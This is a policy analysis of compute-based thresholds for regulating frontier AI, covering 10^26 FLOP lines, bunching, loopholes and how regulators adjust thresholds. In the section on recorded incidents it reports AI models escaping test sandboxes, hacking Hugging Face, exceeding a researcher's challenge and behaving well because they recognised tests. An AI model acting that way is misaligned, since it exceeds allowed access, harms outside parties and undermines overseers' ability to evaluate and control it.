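On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress. He expects AI to speed up algorithmic research further, even if training runs do not grow much, but he still considers compute an important foundation for AI development.

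This is stronger evidence against a 10^26 FLOP threshold than anything published before it. Defenders of compute thresholds expect the most capable models to be among those trained with the most compute, but a regulator who relied on that would have missed most releases from Anthropic, a leading developer. Under the three American state laws, a developer does not have to provide a transparency report for a model below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may still qualify as a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and it may have trained one. But the safety framework that California requires has to cover only the models above the threshold.

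The news was less surprising to anyone who had followed Anthropic's earlier statements. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger, according to the passage Willison quotes on his blog. At Heim and Koessler's rate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, $30 million would have bought about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model trained with twice as much compute would still have been below the 10^26 threshold.

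McCandlish did not give totals for individual models, say which ones were above 10^26 or explain which operations he had counted. The counting method could determine whether a model near 10^26 exceeds it. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, for a total of 6 × 10^25. California's definition also includes reinforcement learning, which raises the total to 8 × 10^25. The European Commission would also count the compute used to generate data, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the figure as compute for a single training run, which leaves unclear whether it includes reinforcement learning or data generation. A model that is "far below" 10^26 would probably stay below it under any of these methods.

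The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's capability data include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that the November model is considerably more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. If any of the three took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, the public could not tell from what McCandlish wrote.

McCandlish says Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If he is right, compute may still rank one company's models fairly well but rank different companies' models much less well, and a legal threshold has to apply across companies. Suppose one developer needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and a rival needs 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train an equally capable one. California's law would cover only the rival's model.

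Outside counts of models above the compute threshold also look less reliable now. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above California's threshold that year. Projections of about 30 such models by 2027 would be too high if they overestimated other developers' compute as they did Anthropic's. A high threshold also limits what the state can learn about AI risks, because a regulator gets little evidence from models that the law does not cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, describes producing such evidence as one of the law's main purposes.

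### Recorded incidents and the legal lines

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the law's definition of a reportable incident. The law requires a report when an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore would not have had to report the incident even if the compute threshold had been 10^20 FLOP. This explanation fits the statute better than the one in IT之家's account of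 McCandlish's post, which attributes the gap to the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP. The incident is good evidence that California defined reportable incidents too narrowly, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence about where the compute threshold should be.

In his September response, Newsom also focused on the definition, asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider incident reporting and mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's summary. The state would not need a compute threshold to decide which companies such standards cover, although it could still use one to decide which to examine most closely.

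Other incidents are just as hard to classify by training compute. KQED reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system in April after a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than he had asked. California alleges that on 20 September an agent based on an unidentified OpenAI research model escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether these models were above or below 10^26. Given what McCandlish disclosed, some of Anthropic's incidents may well have involved models below the threshold.

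The public record is also incomplete. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested these allegations and that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

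Even with a complete list of incidents, comparing incident rates would require knowing how much the larger and smaller models were used. Suppose six of ten incidents involved models above 10^26 FLOP. If those models did a tenth of all agent work, their incident rate was 13.5 times that of the smaller models. If they did 90 percent of the work, their rate was a sixth of the smaller models' rate. Nobody has published the usage figures needed to tell these cases apart.

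In Kaplan's data, larger pre-trained models misbehaved less in automated tests. IT之家 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. A larger model might therefore be less likely to do something harmful but able to do more serious damage when it does. Kaplan warns that models have also become better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may have behaved well partly because they recognised these.

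### Harms that follow the number of users

Fraud and harm to children depend much less on having the best model. A model needs only modest skill to write a convincing scam message or keep a lonely teenager talking. Suppose a companion chatbot runs on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and has 5 million users under 18, while a programming assistant runs on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has 20,000 users under 18. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would cover only the assistant. Yet if one in 10,000 of these users comes to serious harm in a year, 500 of them would be chatbot users and two would be assistant users.

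California's child-safety laws don't set a compute threshold. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These companies may not have trained the models they use.

Breaking into a well-defended company, by contrast, requires a long series of correct steps, so a weak model may cause no damage this way even with a hundred million users, while a single internal copy of a strong model may cause a lot. California legislators acknowledged in a finding in SB 53, quoted by ETO AGORA, that models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

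### Biological models

Specialised biological models are the clearest case of an unusual capability at low compute. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, using about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a fiftieth of the American states'. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, King and colleagues (2025) used smaller Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

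This shows capability at low compute but not harm. The viruses do not infect people, and the researchers still needed a laboratory and considerable expertise to make and test them. Evo 2's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

Lowering the general threshold would not solve this problem. A threshold of 2 × 10^24 would cover many ordinary language models, and Evo 2 would probably still fall outside the laws because they apply to general-purpose models. The revoked executive order's 10^23 threshold for biological models would have covered Evo 2, which used 22 times that much compute. But crossing even a specialised threshold is weak evidence of danger, as the earlier case of xTrimoPGLM suggests. A rule based on the contents of the training data, such as genomes of viruses that infect people, would track the risk more closely.

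### A line that is too high and a line that cannot work

McCandlish's disclosure shows that 10^26 FLOP is too high to cover most of one leading developer's models. Whether any training-compute threshold can work depends on how much compute the capable models took to train. The table compares two invented cases in which developers release ten highly capable general-purpose models in a year. In the clustered case, all ten took between 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, while in the scattered case, some took far less.

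| Line | Capable models covered, clustered | Capable models covered, scattered | Other models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 |
| 10^25 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 60 |
| 10^24 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 300 |

Most frontier models are below 10^26 in both cases, so a legislature could not use that fact to tell which case it is in, but it could use a list of training totals. McCandlish appears to believe something like the clustered case, at least for Anthropic, since the company has supported a threshold of 10^25 and he expects that threshold to cover more Claude models.

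For general-purpose models, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that 10^26 is too high. Pre-training has again become an important source of progress at OpenAI, and developers who save compute by copying the leaders still trail them by months. A lower threshold could therefore catch most new capabilities when they first appear, although it would also catch many harmless models. It would also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 27 months of progress. If it halves every four months, the same reduction offsets about 13 months.

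Training compute is a poor predictor of some harms. No training compute threshold will identify the chatbots that endanger the most children, because the number of children using a chatbot has little to do with how much compute was used to train it. A general threshold will not identify dangerous biological models either, unless it is so low that it also covers hundreds of ordinary models.

### Whether inference compute predicts harm better

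Inference compute should predict harms like fraud better than training compute does, because it rises as more people use a model. But compute per user varies widely. A teenager chatting with a model for an evening might use 10,000 tokens, while a programmer's agent running on the same model might use 10 million in that time. The programmer would account for a thousand times as much compute, even though a child-safety regulator is concerned with the teenager. Counting users, or users under 18, would be more accurate.

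The yearly total of inference compute is close to useless for predicting harms that require a highly capable model. Suppose an agent running on the hypothetical developer's model breaks into another company in 20,000 actions, at 5,000 tokens each. The break-in takes 8 × 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the 8 × 10^26 that the developer performs for its customers in a year. Ten such break-ins would not noticeably change the total, though answering more homework questions could double it.

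## How developers respond to a line and to a charge

A threshold gives developers just above it a strong reason to do less computing and gives other developers none, while a charge gives every developer a weak reason. Either rule can also tempt developers to change what they report instead of how much computing they do.

### Stopping just short of a threshold

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and a law imposes a $5 million duty on any run above 10^26. If the developer stopped at 0.99 × 10^26, it would avoid the duty and save $7.7 million on computing, at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. Stopping short would therefore be more profitable if the weaker model reduced revenue by less than $12.7 million.

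If a charge of $0.5 million per 10^25 FLOP replaced the duty, the developer would still pay $5 million at 10^26 FLOP. Stopping at 0.99 × 10^26 would reduce the charge by only $0.55 million, so the developer would do it only if the net loss were smaller than that. It would also have no reason to choose that size over any other.

Small cuts usually cost little, because if the developer had planned the most profitable size, the last operations added almost no profit. Suppose a 10 percent cut would lose the developer $2 million on net, and the loss grows with the square of the cut. The developer in the example would then stop short of the threshold, but under the charge it would trim its run by only a little over 1 percent. If other developers had similar costs, everyone planning a run between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP would stop just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

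A leading developer has less reason to stay below the threshold. If it expects $10 billion in revenue from a model, losing 0.2 percent of that would cost it more than it would save on compliance and computing. A developer that expects $200 million would stay below unless doing so would cost it more than 6 percent of that revenue. A company that already has one model above the threshold also saves less by keeping the next one below, because it already has the staff and procedures to comply.

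### Bunching in other fields

Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies a period when a firm of that size had to set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. Tax records from 1995 to 2007 show far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47.

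Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French rules cost a firm about a fifth of one worker's wage when it hires its 50th employee, and another 2.3 percent of a wage for each employee after that. Firms that would otherwise have had up to about 58 employees do better by staying at 49. The total cost to the economy is 3.4 percent of GDP in their main estimate, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Both figures include more than the harm of a notch, since the rules also act as a tax on every worker in a larger firm.

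Much of the cluster at 49 employees may come from firms under-reporting their headcount. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated firms' sizes from payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, the spike disappeared. Firms risk heavy fines for errors in their payroll filings, but none for a wrong headcount on a tax return. The share of firms that understated their headcount on the return rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. The share with a works council jumped from around 25 to 60 percent once the declared headcount passed 49, which suggests that in practice the duties depended on the declared number.

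Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data. They found a less distinct jump at 50 but similar costs, because their estimate depends mainly on the number of firms of all sizes above the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues urge caution about such estimates, which assume that firms obey the rules. The payroll evidence gives good reason to doubt that many firms really stop hiring at 49, but it doesn't give good reason to doubt that they respond to the threshold.

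Carmakers respond to thresholds by changing their products as well as their paperwork. American fuel-economy labels round to a whole number, so a car that tests at 29.5 miles per gallon is labelled 30, while one at 29.4 is labelled 29. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) looked at models rated within a tenth of a mile per gallon of a rounding point. In city ratings, 742 of 1,382 were just high enough to round up, compared with the 691 expected by chance. In highway ratings, 791 of 1,424 were high enough, compared with an expected 712. Carmakers can gain a tenth or two of a mile per gallon late in development by using lighter parts or low-friction lubricants, or by adding a spoiler.

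Sallee and Slemrod found a larger imbalance under the Gas Guzzler Tax, an American tax on inefficient cars that rises in steps. They counted 150 models just on the lower-tax side of a step and 99 just on the higher-tax side. Cars exempt from the tax did not show this pattern.

These late changes save fuel, but they cost too much. The tax averages $800 per mile per gallon, so under a smooth version a carmaker would save $80 by improving a car by 0.1 miles per gallon. If the same improvement crosses a step, the carmaker saves $800 and will spend nearly that much to make it. If $800 is also the true harm, Sallee and Slemrod estimate that the late changes cost society $10.50 per car more than they are worth, while a smooth tax would produce a gain of $2.70. Similarly, a developer 1 percent above the 10^26 FLOP line would spend up to $5 million to remove that 1 percent, while under the charge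 removing it would save only $50,000.

The closest environmental example is the US Clean Air Act. Factories that could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year face different permit requirements and stricter standards, which go beyond a reporting duty. The threshold is lower in some heavily polluted areas. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) reports preliminary results from 46,348 facilities, which show substantial bunching just below the thresholds. It estimates that a factory accepts the stricter rules only if its potential emissions would otherwise be about 124 tons or more. Because the threshold applies to potential emissions, an owner can lower a factory's figure by agreeing to run it for fewer hours.

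### Bunching in training compute

If AI developers responded about as strongly as these factories and French firms, few models would fall between 10^26 and roughly 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Public data are too poor to test this convincingly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10^26. By comparison, the French study covered about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

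If 40 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three would be within 10 percent below the threshold. Six or more would fall there by chance about 8 percent of the time, so finding six would be only weak evidence that developers were deliberately staying under the threshold.

Researchers would also need accurate totals, which companies rarely publish. The European Commission accepts errors of 30 percent even from developers, who know their own hardware and methods. Errors that large could hide a gap of 20 percent or create a false one. A cluster of models just below the threshold would not prove that developers were avoiding the rule, since they might have found training methods that need less compute. McCandlish's statement that many of Anthropic's 2026 models were far below 10^26 is not evidence of bunching, because a company that only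 wanted to avoid the threshold would stop just short of it.

### Gaps in what the rules count

A developer can also gain capability in ways that add little or nothing to the compute a law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four such ways in a paper written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force. The last column of the table compares their proposals with the rules of December 2026.

| Method | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy | Current rules |
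|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | About 15 percent more compute gives a measurable gain | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute | The EU and the three states count it |
| Reusing an existing model to train a new one | Up to about ten times less compute | Cover the new model if the old one was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | The EU leaves out the training of a larger "parent" model |
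| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parameters | 20 to 76 percent less compute | Lower the threshold to allow for the saving | The EU and the states count both stages of training, without adjusting for the saving |
| Using more inference per request | 100 to 1,000 times more inference can replace about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total | The EU and the states leave it out |

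The 15 percent figure comes from a scaling law. Test loss varies randomly by about 1 percent, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for an improvement of 2 percent, which takes 14.4 percent more compute. They want to ignore smaller increases in compute because fine-tuning is so common. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

Their remedy would create a new notch, however. If a developer trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and added 14 percent in fine-tuning, the model would stay below the American threshold despite a true total of 1.08 × 10^26. Adding 16 percent would bring all of the fine-tuning into the count and put the model above the threshold. The current laws avoid this by counting everything, which requires more record-keeping.

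Reuse of existing models is harder to deal with, because the amount of compute it saves varies so much. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary ones, while other methods reduced compute by a factor of ten. A threshold ten times lower would be too strict for the distilled models. A rule could instead cover every model trained with the help of one above the threshold. This avoids estimating the saving, but the regulator has to know about the older model. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act applies only to systems on the EU market, so a company could keep the larger model off that market and sell the smaller one there. He adds that this might not work, since the EU can also classify a model by its benchmark results.

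The remedy for inference would let a model's compute total change after release. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might count as a 10^26 model if it used a thousand times the normal computing for each answer. Computing per answer depends on what customers ask and how much they will pay, so a model could cross the threshold months after its release without any change by its developer. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that enforcement would be difficult, and note that the extra cost of every answer limits how much inference computing developers will use.

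Harned finds it unclear how existing rules would treat a system that combines several models. He describes one made of six openly available models that together outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test, although each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

When one company modifies another's model, the law also has to specify which of them is responsible for the result. The European Commission sets the line at modifications that use a third of the original model's training compute, so the line is higher for models trained with more compute.

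| Original training compute (FLOP) | Modification that makes a company a provider (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | More than 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (the hypothetical developer) | More than 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | More than 3.3 × 10^25 |

A modification of 10^25 FLOP would therefore make a company the provider of the smallest model but not of the other two. This makes sense if the aim is to identify large changes, because the same amount of training usually changes a large model less. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a third more compute lowers test loss by about 4 percent, twice the improvement they look for. So the European rule is more lenient than a 15 percent rule, and exempts more of the small firms that adapt other companies' models.

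Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A fixed threshold like this is easier to apply than a relative one, because the company doing the fine-tuning doesn't have to know how much compute the original developer used.

Both approaches have trouble with a series of small changes. Suppose one firm adds 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training to the hypothetical developer's model, and a second firm adds the same amount to the modified model. Together they increase the original model's training compute by 61 percent, but if each counts only its own work, neither becomes a provider under the one-third rule.

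### Training at several sites

Developers can avoid a rule that applies to single sites by dividing a training run among several data centres, but this does not avoid a threshold on the model's training compute, because the total stays the same. Harned notes that the American executive order's reporting rule for clusters applied only to single data centres, while SB 1047 used the same speed thresholds without requiring the cluster to be in one data centre.

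Dividing a run among data-centre owners also makes a developer's figures harder to check. Hyperdimensional gives the example of rules requiring data-centre owners to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. If a customer divided a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four unrelated owners, each would see only 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could collect records from all four and add them up by customer, but it would need the power to request records of jobs below the threshold.

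A developer may split a training run across several sites for reasons other than evasion, such as finding it easier to get two gigawatts of power in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one. When Hyperdimensional discussed this method in autumn 2024, nobody knew how many sites a run could use or how far apart they could be, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model as it trains.

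### Responses to a charge

The simplest response to a charge on computing done within a country is to compute somewhere else. At $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical developer would owe $80 million a year for serving its customers. If that computing costs $560 million a year, at the same price per operation as training, the developer would save money by moving it abroad if foreign computing cost less than 14 percent more. A charge based on where the customers are, like the token tax, would remove this incentive. The EU's threshold also avoids it, because it applies to models sold in the EU wherever developers trained them.

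Pollution rules show how large such a shift can be. *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016) studied factories in American counties with stricter air rules. Regulating an average plant raised air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants by 13 percent, which offset 57 percent of the reductions by regulated firms. Regulated plants also more than doubled their water pollution. *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same law, found large and lasting declines in employment and sales at regulated plants, partly because some of them closed.

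Computing might be easier to move than a factory because a company can send its work over a network to existing chips elsewhere. But customers who need fast answers or must keep their data in the country would limit the shift. How much the shift matters depends on the purpose of the charge. Moving a data centre relieves the local grid but doesn't help the climate unless the new site uses cleaner power.

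A developer can also use fewer operations and spend more on something else. Suppose it could buy better training data for $15 million and reach the same capability with 2 × 10^25 fewer FLOP. That would save $14 million in computing, so without a charge the developer would not buy the data. A charge of $1 million per 10^25 FLOP raises the saving to $16 million, so the developer buys it. The run uses less electricity, but the government collects $2 million less from an equally capable model. Larger French firms similarly use longer hours, more skilled staff or more equipment instead of extra workers, according to Garicano and colleagues.

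### Relabelling and low-precision arithmetic

If different kinds of computing are charged at different rates, developers gain by labeling their computing as a kind with a lower rate. Sallee and Slemrod report that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows instead of panels and upholstered seats in the back. In Indonesia, where motorcycles were taxed less than cars, a three-wheeled motorcycle with room for eight passengers appeared.

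An AI company could meet a cap by relabeling computing, without building anything. In the earlier example of California's proposed quarterly reports, AI agents' own experiments took up 28 million of a company's 218 million chip-hours, or 13 percent. Under a 10 percent cap, the company could comply by describing 6.2 million of those hours as experiments designed by its staff. If an agent suggests an experiment and an employee approves it, the company might honestly use either label.

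Thresholds that exclude some kinds of computing also give developers a reason to classify more of their work as exempt. The European Commission doesn't count safety testing or failed experiments toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a developer slightly above it has a reason to label more experiments as failed. Charging a single rate for all computing would remove this incentive, but it would also tax safety research as heavily as everything else.

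Developers and regulators could also disagree about what counts as one operation. Models can do much of their arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones, and many AI chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast. With a charge per operation, an hour on the same chip would then cost about twice as much. If the hypothetical developer served its customers with 8-bit arithmetic, it could argue that each operation should count as half, which would cut its bill from $80 million to $40 million a year. A charge per chip-hour would avoid this dispute but would be the same for old and new chips.

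Under a threshold, the same argument matters only to developers within a factor of two of the line. The wording of the rule can matter too. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the American order and SB 1047 as counting "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. A developer that trained partly with integer arithmetic could claim those operations do not count in Europe.

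New model designs may add to the confusion. Harned describes one that avoids matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computing in ordinary models. Researchers had tested the design only in models of up to about 3 billion parameters, far smaller than models near any threshold.

### What a regulator has to measure

Under a threshold, a developer needs to know only whether it is above or below the line, so a rough estimate is enough for most developers. If estimates can be wrong by 30 percent in either direction, only developers with estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would be unsure whether they had crossed the EU threshold of 10^25. Under a charge, a 30 percent error on an $80 million bill would be $24 million, and the developer would need a new total for every billing period.

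The two rules also give different developers a reason to underreport their compute. The table shows what a developer would save by reporting 5 percent less than it used, under the $5 million duty above 10^26 FLOP and under the charge of $0.5 million per 10^25 FLOP.

| True total (FLOP) | Saving under the threshold | Saving under the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 0 | $0.2m |
| 1.03 × 10^26 | $5m | $0.3m |
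| 3.6 × 10^26 | 0 | $0.9m |

A regulator enforcing the threshold should therefore concentrate on developers that report totals just below it. A regulator enforcing the charge has to audit developers of every size, but should spend the most time on the largest. A small, honest mistake near the threshold can wrongly impose or remove the whole duty, while under the charge it makes the bill slightly wrong.

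The French payroll records suggest basing either rule on figures that companies already have to get right for another reason. A cloud company's bill is one example, because the seller loses money if it records too few chip-hours. A developer that owns its chips doesn't receive a bill for using them, but the regulator could check the developer's reports against electricity meters. This would help with a charge on all computing, but it would not show how much of the power went into training a particular model.

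## Where the line is set, how it moves, and rules that combine both forms

A compute threshold goes out of date even if every developer measures its training runs honestly. Training runs get bigger, so more models pass the threshold each year. Developers also learn to get the same capability from fewer operations, so models that the legislature meant to cover fall below it. A legislature can therefore hear complaints in the same year that the threshold is too low and that it is too high.

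### How a fixed line ages

The table tracks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It uses an invented growth rate, with the largest training run quadrupling in compute each year, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months.

| Years after the law | Largest training run (FLOP) | Largest run as a multiple of the line | Compute needed to match an original 10^25 model |
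|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^26 | 80 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1,280 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

After four years, the law covers models that use less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest one. It also exempts a developer that builds a model as capable as the ones that originally worried the legislature with a sixty-fourth of their compute.

Which error matters more depends on what the regulator is looking for. Abilities that no model has shown before should appear first near the frontier, so a regulator looking for those should raise the line as the largest training run grows. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because bigger models now exist, and the line has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is to keep covering models with that ability. After two years in the table, a line at 1.6 × 10^26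 would be as close to the frontier as the original was, while a line at 1.3 × 10^24 would cover the same capability as the original did.

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, up from about 20 in Pistillo and Villalobos's count six months earlier. Far fewer have passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent intervals). They also expect each year to add more models than the year before, so a regulator with a fixed staff would have less and less time for each one. McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to give more weight to the lower end of the 10^26 forecast.

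LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in its comments on California's draft policy report that lawmakers need some threshold, but that any threshold will become obsolete, so they should write definitions that can be updated quickly and often. It still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer.

### Lines that follow the largest model

A legislature could set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning examined a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, a workload that a small office could plan for.

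A developer cannot apply such a rule alone, because it does not know how much compute its rivals used. One unusually large run could also raise the line enough to exempt every other developer. Suppose the record is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line is at 4 × 10^25. If one company then completes a run of 5 × 10^27, the line rises to 5 × 10^26, and the law no longer covers the previous record-holder or anyone else below it, although their models are no less dangerous than before. A regulator could avoid both problems by collecting totals in confidence, basing the line on the fifth-largest run, and publishing one figure for the year ahead.

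Even a well-designed relative line would not adjust for gains in algorithmic efficiency. McCandlish thinks better algorithms could drive much of the coming progress. If the leaders relied on them instead of building bigger runs, the line would not move, while smaller and smaller runs would produce the same capability.

A threshold set in dollars also moves in terms of compute, even if nobody amends it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At Heim and Koessler's rate, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price of computing halves every 2.1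 years, the same sum buys 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after one halving. The threshold therefore adjusts for cheaper hardware, but it rises further above the compute that a dangerous capability requires.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define frontier models by what they can do instead of by a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That definition would not become too broad or too narrow over time, but somebody would have to test a model to know whether the law applied to it.

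### Who may change the number

| Rule | Who changes the line | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which either can extend to six |
| California SB 53 | The Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Advice due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that |
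| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years; changes take effect after 180 days or more |

A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission writes under a power the original law gave it. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission could therefore lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 or raise it to 10^26 without a new law, provided that neither Parliament nor the Council objected.

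The California Department of Technology must assess three of the law's definitions each year (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer), but it can only recommend changes. Under the statute, it must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. All three criteria favour a count of operations over a capability test. The department must also follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes, so if Congress enacted a threshold of 10^26 operations, California would have a reason to keep its own.

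Under the same statute, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development. The current threshold is too high to do that if, as McCandlish said, some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. The department could recommend a lower threshold in its first report, due within four weeks. But the Legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt it, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by nearly two-thirds in the year between the report and the new threshold taking effect.

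The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best separates developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from other developers, and take algorithmic efficiency into account. Improved efficiency is mostly a reason to lower the thresholds, which the bill would not allow.

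A power only to raise the threshold does protect small companies from an agency that wants to widen its own reach, and it leaves any expansion of the law to Congress. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a generally favourable commentary on the bill, recommends the opposite, a threshold that the official can lower. The official is more likely to need to lower the threshold than to raise it, given how much capability developers now get from less than 10^26 FLOP. The 180-day delay is also odd, since a higher threshold only relieves developers of duties, and they hardly need six months to prepare for that.

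### Anthropic's draft bill and Sacks's objection

Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI in June 2026 and has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover only companies that train very large models and either have annual AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the draft bill, covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular outside reviews. The bill would set the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

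David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized that number on 17 October. He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

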